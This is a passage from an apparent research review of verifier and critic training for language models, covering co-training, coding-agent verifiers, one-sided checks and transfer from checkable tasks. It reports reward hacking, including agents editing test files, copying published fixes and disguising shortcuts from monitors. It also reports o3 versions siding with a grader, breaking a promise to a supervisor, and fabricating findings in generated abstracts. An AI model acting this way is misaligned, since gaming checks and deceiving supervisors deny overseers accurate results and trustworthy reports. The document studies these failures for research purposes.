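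Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. The first was a version of Countdown in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. The second used about 103,000 problems with known answers from DeepMath. For the third, poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a short request that each poem might have answered.

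The baselines without a verifier included imitating the experts' answers directly, DPO with the experts' answers as the preferred ones, and a reward based on how probable the model found the expert's answer. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against the original poem for the third:

| Task and model size | Before training | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | RLVR |
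|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0% | 6.6% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat the best baseline by 13.7 points on Countdown. With the 7B model, its lead was 8.2 points on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. It trailed RLVR by 3.3 points on Countdown and by 6.7 to 9.6 on DeepMath.

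The DeepMath result is weaker evidence about learning from experts than it seems, because Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions. Each "expert answer" was only a final answer, such as π, so the critic had no expert reasoning or style to learn from. RARO gives the critic this answer and the generator's without saying which is which, so the critic has to work out the problem itself. The experiment shows that the game can recover much of the signal from an answer key.

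Poetry is the only open-ended task of the three. GPT-5 judged 256 test poems against the originals, and the 7B model won a quarter of the comparisons, while a generator as good as the poets would win about half. The training rewards did not depend on GPT-5, so the generator could not learn to exploit it directly, but GPT-5's judgments may differ from readers'. Training was also less steady than on maths, and the rewards and poem quality rose and fell.

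The poetry critic's judgement looks weaker in another test. Cai and colleagues had the 7B model write 16 answers to each question and used the critic to run a knockout tournament between them. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the win rate on poetry stayed at 25.0%, though with the 3B model the poetry win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%. The critic had learned to compare a generated poem with a poet's, which does not necessarily help it choose between two generated poems. Its explanations are not very reliable either. In one published example, it first describes a poem as relating directly to the Titanic disaster and later writes that the poem "doesn't explicitly use tragedy".

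### Resemblance and merit

If the critic works well, the generator learns to write like the experts, which can limit quality. Suppose only 2% of experienced shopkeepers would recommend cutting the price of a candle, while the generator recommends it half the time. For a report recommending the cut, D is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.5), or about 0.04, whatever the cut would do to profits. The shop whose rivals charge £9.50 would gain £50 a week from the cut, but training would still push the generator away from recommending it, unless the examples included similar shops.

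RARO rewards its critic for picking the expert's answer even when the generator's is better, so comparing pairs does not remove the problem. This does not matter in maths, where no answer is better than a correct one. It has not mattered yet for poems either, because the generator's poems still lose to the expert's three times out of four.

A more immediate danger is that the critic learns the experts' style instead of what makes their answers good. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*) could observe this because their critic was a simple formula based on eight features of a reply, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 wrote the expert replies, which averaged 532 tokens. The formula rewarded length, and when the researchers froze it, the generator's average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, an expert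 reply outscored a generator reply in only about 8% of comparisons.

When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the critic to the generator's latest replies, the average reply length stayed near 648 tokens. A separate judge preferred the resulting model to the original in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% for the model trained with a frozen critic. This is strong evidence for co-training when the generator can exploit a shortcut in the critic. When the researchers removed that shortcut by dropping length from the formula, updating the critic mattered much less (84.6% with updates, 83.7% without).

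Updating the critic cannot correct it when an output imitates expert writing well but is false. In their hardest test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. People with or studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract beside a generated one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, slightly more than chance. They made this mistake 37% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the fake. A panel of five language models made the mistake less often than people did, at 35%.

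The generated abstracts became more coherent during training, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the model had no findings to report, so it made them up. Real abstracts cite such findings, and the critic could not check whether the model's were true. A generator trained on shopkeepers' reports could likewise learn to cite a successful price cut that never happened. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the critic.

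These critics do not have to predict consequences, because their ground truth is who wrote an answer, not what happened after someone used it. They may still pick up some of the experts' predictive knowledge, such as the shopkeepers' habit of recommending price cuts mainly where rivals are nearby. But the training does not use sales data, so the critics cannot learn where the shopkeepers are wrong.

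### Adding a correctness reward

Where an automatic check exists, a critic trained on examples can cover what the check leaves out. Damani and colleagues multiply the two:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

In a method called VARL, the critic is a separate model that sees one output at a time and estimates the chance that a human wrote it. An incorrect output gets a reward of 0 whatever the estimate, while a correct one gets 0.6 if the estimate is 60% and 0.05 if it is 5%.

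The first task was fixing bugs in Python programs. A programmer usually wants a small change that is easy to review, but a model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, even though it was prompted not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR, and its edits were close in size to human edits. With the critic's reward alone, the model learned to make small edits but did not get better at fixing bugs. The size of an edit is visible in every example, but the critic has to infer whether the edit is correct.

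The second test used Countdown-Code, where a model can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. The model trained with RLVR soon learned to do this, and when Damani and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it still cheated more than 96% of the time. The model trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. It had begun to cheat around step 30, but cheating then became a sign that an output came from the generator, so the critic gave such outputs lower scores. This worked even though a tenth of the examples contained cheating. If most of them had, the critic would have had little basis for penalizing it.

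Multiplying the rewards was important here. When the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer still earned the full point for passing the check.

On Countdown-Code too, the critic alone barely improved accuracy in Damani and colleagues' experiment, whereas Bou and colleagues reached 87.8% without a correctness reward. Damani and colleagues' critic started as a copy of a 3-billion-parameter generator and trained for one pass through the data. Bou and colleagues' best critic was about ten times as large and trained for 4,000 steps, which probably explains much of the difference.

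For stories, the check was itself a language model's preference between the generated story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model, GPT-5.5. Training on the preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human ones. The mix of tones in VARL's stories was closer to that in the human stories. VARL's critic read short summaries of each story's plot, characters and style, because a critic that read the full text relied heavily on length and made training unstable.

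### Training a task-setter and a solver without experts

The methods above need a supply of good human or model answers. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, dispense with these by training one model to set open-ended tasks and another to solve them. Both start from the same model, and a frozen copy of that model acts as the judge. The steps are:

1. The task-setter reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task, such as a question that needs a long answer or a request for a plan.
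2. The judge checks that the task is clear and based on the article, then writes a rubric from the source material.
3. The solver, which has not seen the article, searches for information and writes several answers.
4. The judge marks each answer against the rubric.

The solver's reward is mainly the share of criteria that its answer meets. If m is the solver's average mark on a task, the task-setter's reward for difficulty is:

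reward = 1 − |m − 0.5| / 0.5

The reward is 1 for a task on which the solver averages 0.5, but only 0.2 for one on which it averages 0.9. This favours tasks of medium difficulty, which give GRPO the strongest training signal. The two models train in turns, so the tasks become harder as the solver improves.

After three rounds, average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks had risen from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training on about 9,000 tasks from existing collections gave average scores of 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0, respectively. The solver also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, although it had not trained on any. A language model graded all these benchmarks.

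The article replaces the expert as the source of ground truth. The judge can write a demanding rubric because it has read something the solver has to find. When Kwan and colleagues varied the judge's size, a smaller model could mark answers against a rubric almost as well as a larger one, but rubrics written by a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average benchmark score by 2.8 points. Those rubrics often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could meet them. An article about a shop's past winter could also supply a rubric, but it would reward finding out what that shop did, which may not be what the candle shop should do next.

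SCOPE also gives evidence that the task-setter needs to keep learning. With Qwen3-8B, freezing the task-setter after the first round cut the gain over the next two rounds from 3.4 points to 0.8. The solver's average mark drifted up to 0.71 because the tasks had become too easy.

The judge never changes, so Kwan and colleagues had to stop both models from exploiting it. The judge scored long answers higher, so they reduced the reward for any answer over 1,024 tokens. Without this penalty, the solver shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and its benchmark average fell to 32.8. Without the checks on tasks, the task-setter increasingly wrote generic requests that ignored the article, and the average fell to 37.4. Both averages are below the 37.7 that the model scored before training, although after two rounds these versions were doing about as well as the full system.

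## Coding agents: what happens when the verifier stays fixed

A fixed verifier like Kwan and colleagues' judge causes more trouble in training coding agents, because an agent that can run commands and browse the web has many ways to pass a test without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes four verifiers for such agents and argues that no fixed verifier stays effective as the generator improves.

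### Why training widens the gap

The team starts from the claim that every verifier is only a proxy for what the user wants. Users cannot list all their wishes in advance, and often discover one only when an output violates it. The shop owner who asks for more customers would reject a plan to give the candles away, but would probably not think to forbid it.

Training then pushes the generator towards outputs that satisfy the proxy but not the user. GRPO gives a legitimate fix and a shortcut the same reward if both pass. If the agent passes only once in sixteen attempts at a hard bug, by copying a published fix, training strongly reinforces the copying. Copying also works on every other bug with a published fix, so the agent has many chances to learn it.

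*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect verifier raises average reward but lowers correctness. In simple one-step decision problems, auditing some responses and using the results to correct the training reduced hacking and raised correctness.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards from deliberately flawed verifiers. The model had to explain the decisions of rules written as code, so an exact verifier could score every explanation. When the flawed verifier was too lenient, the model's true score ended up lower than with the exact verifier in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats.

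A verifier can also stop being useful even if the generator never exploits it. If nearly every output passes, GRPO gets almost no training signal. The Qwen team calls this saturation.

The team says that sustained training against an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. The two experiments show only that this can happen, and the claim does not cover every fixed verifier. Lean's rules for checking proofs need not change as provers improve, because they test exactly what matters, which is whether a proof is valid. The claim is more plausible where nobody has fully written down what counts as success. In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a reply apparently from the team adds that each hack is informative because it reveals something people wanted but had not managed to express.

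### Tests for bug fixes

The team's first verifier uses tests from real projects on GitHub. When a programmer had fixed a bug and added tests for the fix, the team's software restored the code to its state before the fix but kept the tests. It then confirmed that the tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code.

Some of the tests did not match the request. One request was only the words "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another set of tests accepted a message only if it reproduced the original programmer's typo. The team therefore built a quality judge, an agent that explores each project and flags unclear requests and mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

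Better tasks did not stop agents from cheating. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where a task did not need it, but in 4.32% of attempts the agent still retrieved a solution, such as the original programmer's fix. Of these attempts, 72.34% passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Attempts in which the agent searched outside the project for information about the fix passed slightly more often than average (61.69%). Attempts that involved any of the other five kinds of shortcut, such as editing the tests, passed less often than average. The team takes these lower rates as a sign that its precautions had worked, but the rates may be lower because agents turn to such shortcuts mainly when they are stuck on a hard bug.

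The tests check only the finished code, so the team added a monitor that checks how the agent produced it. The monitor compares the agent's commands, web requests and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalises the agent for any match. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds new kinds of shortcut to the list.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed the tests. A pass counts as hacked if it triggered the monitor and clean if it did not.

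| Benchmark | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 | 0.70 | 36.49 | 64.98 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 | 0.84 | 50.73 | 66.33 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61 | 0.13 | 33.43 | 50.27 |
| Average | 28.57 | 0.56 | 40.22 | 60.53 |

The experiment compares training with and without the monitor, so the monitor produced these changes. The introduction to *The Verification Horizon*, however, credits them to the quality judge and the monitor together.

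The total pass rate, counting both hacked and clean passes, was 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it. A developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. The rise in clean passes probably overstates the gain in skill, because the unmonitored agent might have properly fixed some of the bugs where it took a shortcut. However, the unmonitored agent's clean pass rate fell sharply late in training, while the monitored agent's did not.

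The monitor also determines which passes count as clean, so a shortcut it misses would raise the clean score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests testing for this by rescoring the outputs with a panel of verifiers not used in training. If a generator does well with its own verifier but fails with the panel, it has probably only learned to satisfy that verifier, because a generator that has really improved should do well with both.

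The Qwen team did not compare its updated monitor with a fixed one. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, made at the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers repaired faulty tests and other weaknesses as the agent discovered them during training. Across 20 experiments, this cut the cumulative rate of reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. On new tasks, the share the agent solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repairing the weaknesses only before training worked less well, because some appeared only as the agent improved. This is good evidence for updating the verifier, at least when developers can find and fix its weaknesses.

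### A judge that clicks on the page

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or have a menu that doesn't open. To score web pages, the Qwen team first used a language model that read the code, looked at screenshots and applied a rubric of about 26 items. Across 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905, depending on the judge model. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual page comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual outputs, so ranking models accurately is weak evidence that a judge will work well in training.

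Generators trained against judges that saw only code and screenshots wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The judges also couldn't see anything that appeared only after a click, so they had to infer from the code what the page would do.

The team's replacement judge scores a recording of the page in use, together with the code. To make the recording, a language model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and a program carries them out in a real browser. A generator trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and its code stayed about the same length. As with RLAC's validator, running the output removes much of the need to predict its behaviour. The judge still has to decide whether the page looks good, and the team says qualities such as natural animation remain hard for it to assess.

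### Users as verifiers

Programmers often reveal in their next message whether a coding assistant's last answer was any good. "Revert to the previous version" is a clear rejection, and a report that the program now crashes is a less direct one. In 125,528 conversations between Alibaba's senior engineers and an assistant, a language model labeled 76.6% of the engineers' replies after the opening requests as neutral, 20.0% as negative and only 3.5% as positive.

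The team trained directly on the conversations rather than training a reward model on these labels, because it expected a stronger generator to exploit any fixed summary of what users want. Its simplest method imitated all the assistant's answers but gave rejected ones less weight. Average accuracy on three bug-fixing benchmarks was 41.8% with equal weights and 44.4% when rejected answers had a weight of 0.8, but it fell to 35.1% at 0.5 and 37.2% at zero, so rejected answers evidently contain a lot worth learning.

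Changing the weight only makes the model imitate a bad answer less strongly. The team's next method, Span-KTO, trains the model to make rejected answers less likely and approved ones more likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The model still learns to imitate neutral answers. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8% with Span-KTO. On the company's own benchmark, it rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

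These engineers could often run the code before replying, so they had often seen some of the results when they judged it. People who ask for advice usually have to react before they know how it turned out, and in Liang and colleagues' marketplace, training on such reactions taught a chatbot to mislead customers. The Qwen team's experiment does not test whether a model would learn to mislead the engineers in the same way, because the team collected their feedback only once and never trained the model on their reactions to its new answers.

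### An agent that grades whole projects

When an agent has to build a complete program from a written description, nobody can prepare tests for every design it might choose. The team's fourth verifier is another agent, which turns the description into a checklist, tests the program and gives it a score. To evaluate this verifier, the team had various models rebuild 104 existing projects from descriptions, then compared the verifier's scores with results from each project's original tests.

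The main problems came from the verifier. At first it often judged code only by reading it, so the team told it to write and run tests. With that instruction, it picked the best of up to four programs 57.9% of the time. But it tested functions one at a time and missed programs that could not start. It also sometimes repaired a program before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard a failed test. After the team corrected these habits and told it to read less of the code, it picked the best program 67.4% of the time. Adding more rules lowered the figure to 59.6%.

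Even the improved verifier is fairly inaccurate. Programs that it scored at 8 out of 10 or higher, the team's threshold for a pass, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the original tests. The team used it to select about 9,000 examples for further training, and training on them raised a model's score on such tasks from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on the same number of random examples raised the score to 21.61, and training on about twice as many unselected examples raised it to 24.75.

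The team proposes updating this verifier as the generator improves but has not yet done so. The team also has not used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how quickly a generator would learn to exploit the verifier.

### What a failed test proves

A program that gives the wrong output on a valid test has a fault, but one that passes may still fail on an input that nobody tried. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by checking whether programs that pass the visible tests also pass hidden ones. The visible tests cover each feature on its own, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would.

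In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call a check one-sided if its rejections are reliable but its passes are not. On CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, problems had an average of 1.9 public tests and 12 tests in total. Every program that failed a public test was wrong, but so were 20.7% of those that passed. Rejections are only this reliable if the test is valid, and the test with the typing error was not.

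Their method, NOPO, therefore learns only from failures. For each failed output, the loss is:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(β × log(p/p₀)))

Here p is the probability that the model gives the output, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. Training lowers p, but the updates shrink as p falls further below p₀, so the model doesn't keep changing to avoid mistakes that training has already made rare.

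A failed attempt shows what to avoid but not what to do instead, so NOPO multiplies the loss on each failure by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. With 16 attempts, 8 failures have a combined weight of 8 × 0.5 = 4, and 12 failures have a combined weight of 12 × 0.25 = 3. If all 16 fail, the combined weight is zero, because there is no successful attempt to move the model towards.

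The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The last three columns show the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, according to the full tests or the answer key.

| Benchmark | Passes that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.62% | 15.89% | 19.52% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.44% | 36.17% | 39.61% |
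| CodeContests (code) | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.18% | 43.75% | 50.47% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.25% | 74.38% | 79.37% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.78% | 74.44% | 75.33% |

NOPO helped least on OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own answers and caught only an eighth of its mistakes. With the larger Qwen3-8B, NOPO did slightly worse there than GRPO. The models were trained and tested on the same problems, though training used only the weaker checks. When Xu and colleagues trained on CodeContests and tested on three other sets of programming problems, NOPO averaged 29.49%, compared with 23.30% for GRPO and 23.66% before training.

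With one attempt per problem, GRPO solved 37.23% of CodeContests problems and NOPO solved 26.87%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 66.95% at least once and GRPO solved 48.54%, which was below the untrained model's 51.05%. GRPO seems to concentrate on a few approaches that pass, while NOPO keeps more variety. To benefit from that variety, a user has to identify the right program among many wrong ones, which takes a better verifier than the one used in training.

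NOPO also doesn't penalise a shortcut that passes. It makes failed outputs less likely, which makes all the others more likely, including such shortcuts. The checks of arithmetic and stock in the candle price report are also one-sided. A report that left out its sales forecast could pass them, so NOPO could still favour it.

### Siding with the grader

A generator trained against a flawed verifier might learn a few particular tricks, or it might learn to work out what the verifier rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the verifier rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one trying to do what the developer wants.

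Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its verifier, which they call the grader. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is:

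gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when users prefer it

The documents set the grader's preference against that of users, which rules out the possibility that a helpful model followed the grader because it assumed users shared its preference. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

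They then tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When users' preferences conflicted with the leadership's, the degree to which the models favored one over the other changed much less.

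Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version could therefore be more honest or far less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

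Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing them. On one style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

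The trend over time comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and is weak evidence about models after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend.

### Whether co-training removes the incentive

Co-training can stop a particular shortcut from working, as when RLAC's critic learns to find a new kind of mistake. But the generator is still rewarded for satisfying whichever verifier is in use. If the verifier changes every round, a fixed trick soon fails, while the ability to work out what the current verifier rewards remains useful. Co-training might therefore encourage reward-seeking more than a fixed verifier does, even as it reduces visible hacking. Nobody has tested this. Højmark and colleagues did not study a co-trained verifier, and the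 co-training experiments did not measure reward-seeking.

The effect probably depends on how developers change the verifier. Lu and colleagues at Tencent point out that a penalty for suspicious behaviour leaves the shortcut in place and rewards the agent for disguising it. Repairing the test removes the benefit of the shortcut. Their repairs also stopped the agent from exploiting kinds of loophole that were absent from its training, which is evidence that it did not simply switch to other loopholes.

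A reward-seeking agent might pass that test too, because doing the work is the best way to satisfy a sound verifier. It would behave differently only where it believed the verifier rewarded something else or no verifier was present. Developers could look for this by training two copies of a model, one against a fixed verifier and one against a verifier they keep repairing. They would then measure the gap in favour of the grader at several stages of each run.

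## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Unlike a bug fix, the winter advice has no test that a developer could repair if it were faulty. One way round this is to train models on checkable tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The generator might give better advice because maths and code have taught it to reason carefully, or the verifier might judge advice better because it has practised on answers that can be marked against a key. Each possibility needs its own evidence. RL Tango's generator improved on logic puzzles, but those are also checkable, so the result doesn't show whether either skill carries over to open-ended tasks.

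### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained on maths and a model trained on conversation usually differ in both their training prompts and the kind of reward they received. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied these two factors separately. Most of its runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model not yet trained to act as an assistant. Each run made 15 passes over about 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm (PPO) and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

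The prompts came from three collections. One held competition maths problems, and another held questions with known answers from several subjects, mostly scientific. The third held open-ended chat requests, such as help with planning a school science project or finding somewhere cheap to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that scored the whole reply without a reference answer.

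MATH500 measures accuracy on 500 competition problems. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 consist of open-ended requests, and a language model judges whether each reply beats one from an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval's score also corrects for length, since judges tend to prefer long replies. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
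| Maths with a rule verifier | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved maths about as much as maths training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned maths or statistics. The two scores differed by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, which is less than the two-point change Yin and colleagues saw when they repeated one of their other runs with a different random seed. The two models were also nearly equal on HumanEval's programming problems (82.9% and 82.3%, up from 58.5%).

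In the other direction, the skill carried over only partly. Maths training produced 71% of chat training's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% on AlpacaEval.

Even that may overstate how much reasoning skill carried over. The share of the model's Arena-Hard replies that hit the length limit fell from a quarter before maths training to 3% after it. A model that finishes more of its answers will win more comparisons even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

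Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer as an assistant. Maths training raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised it to 45.9. This suggests that much of the first model's gain came from learning to behave like an assistant. But the Llama model learned little maths (its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8), so it had less new skill to carry over.

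### Why the reward mattered more for some prompts

Changing the reward while keeping the prompts the same made little difference on maths problems and a large difference on broader questions. The table gives AlpacaEval scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Prompts | With a verifier | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Several subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | 46.5 (verifier for the maths half only) | 54.0 |
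| Chat | – | 61.2 |

Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether the answer is right, so a reward model has little else to reward. Replies to an economics question can differ more in how clear or useful they are. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives two replies with the same answer the same score, so training with it cannot favour the better explanation.

More checkable data did not seem to help. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same model on 46 times as many questions, drawn from several subjects, and it scored 30.3.

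In the mixed runs, half the prompts were maths problems and half were chat requests. Using the reward model for both halves gave 78.6 on MATH500 and 76.6 on Arena-Hard, so the model gained most of both skills. Using the rule verifier for the maths half gave 81.0 and 76.3. The higher maths score could be due to chance, because a second run with only the reward model reached 80.6. Using the verifier also lowered the AlpacaEval score by about seven points, which is too much to be due to chance.

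The order of training also mattered. When maths training followed chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on maths first and then chat gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8. The Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80 in either order. Training on checkable tasks can therefore reduce a model's open-ended skill, at least as measured by AlpacaEval.

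Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model improved maths performance because it had learned something about correctness and good reasoning. It may also have drawn out ability that the language model already had. With 1,000 chat prompts, HumanEval accuracy was already as high as with 5,000, and MATH500 accuracy had risen by more than half of its eventual gain. A thousand conversations are unlikely to have taught the language model much new mathematics. The AlpacaEval score, by contrast, rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000.

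### What the open-ended scores measure

The size of the chat model's lead depends on the judge. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the responses for the scores above. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the lead over the maths-trained model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The order stayed the same, and the lead on Arena-Hard also remained after correcting for length and formatting. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the experiment did not cover larger models, long, multi-step tasks, or models that reason at length before replying.

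The experiment shows that a developer who has a reward model trained on a large collection of human preferences can get good results from few prompts, and that an answer key is a poor substitute for that model. It does not show that reinforcement learning can produce open-ended skill without human judgements of open-ended replies, because the reward model had already learned from such judgements.

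The training reward and the benchmarks also both measure roughly which reply a reader prefers on seeing it. Nobody followed the advice and reported what happened. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, ratings rose while customers bought worse products. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence that a model's winter advice would bring more people into the shop.

### A critic that practises on checkable tasks

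The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed the training of its model Kimi K2 (2025) around the hope that a verifier's judgement carries over. Kimi K2 acts as both generator and critic:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge replies from collections of preferences, some public and some the company's own.
2. As the generator, it writes several replies to an open-ended request.
3. As the critic, it compares the replies in pairs using rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward.
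4. The model also attempts checkable tasks, and the results continually update the critic.

Some rubrics describe the values Moonshot AI wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic can weigh most of them against its own judgement.

On the candle sum, the answer key shows that a reply of £289.80 is better than one of £299.80, however confident the second sounds. A critic that learned to look past confidence might also notice when a report on candle prices contradicts its own figures. But the key contains nothing about customers, so practising on such sums cannot teach the critic whether a 10% price cut would raise sales by a third. Practice might help the critic work through the consequences of what it already believes, but it adds no evidence about demand or about what the owner wants, and the critic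 needs both to estimate V = E[U(outcome)].

The attempts in step 4 come from the current generator, so the critic keeps up with the generator's latest mistakes, but only those that an answer key can reveal. If the generator learned to win comparisons by flattering the shop owner, maths problems would not expose this. Moonshot AI relies on rubrics to catch such tricks, but a rubric covers only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

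Moonshot AI credits the method as a whole with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want. It did not publish an ablation comparing Kimi K2 with a version whose critic received no updates from checkable tasks, so it is unknown whether those updates helped, or by how much. A fair test would compare three critics: one frozen after the first step, one updated on checkable tasks, and one updated on the same number of new human preferences. People would then judge how well each critic ranked open-ended replies it had not seen.

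Kimi K2's training included a simulator of software tools, which Moonshot AI describes as functionally equivalent to a world model. The company used the simulator to produce examples of tool use, and supplemented it with real software where accuracy was essential. The critic's published procedure uses rubrics and comparisons, and does not simulate what would happen if someone followed the advice in a response.

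### What predicts a verifier's accuracy

There is no direct test of a critic like Kimi K2's, so the next best evidence comes from comparing accurate verifiers with inaccurate ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering maths, exam questions in 14 subjects and logical reasoning about written passages. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

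Verifiers accepted more of the right solutions when the problem was easy, but how often they rejected wrong ones had no clear relation to difficulty. Zhou and colleagues examined individual cases and suspect that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which would lead it to reject a right solution.

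This habit could do more harm on open-ended tasks because two very different answers can both be right, unlike two different final answers to a maths problem. If a verifier drafted its own winter plan for a shop around a candle-making class, it might mark down a good plan for longer opening hours merely for being different.

The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B tended to contradict itself, while Qwen3-32B would make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so nothing later looked odd.

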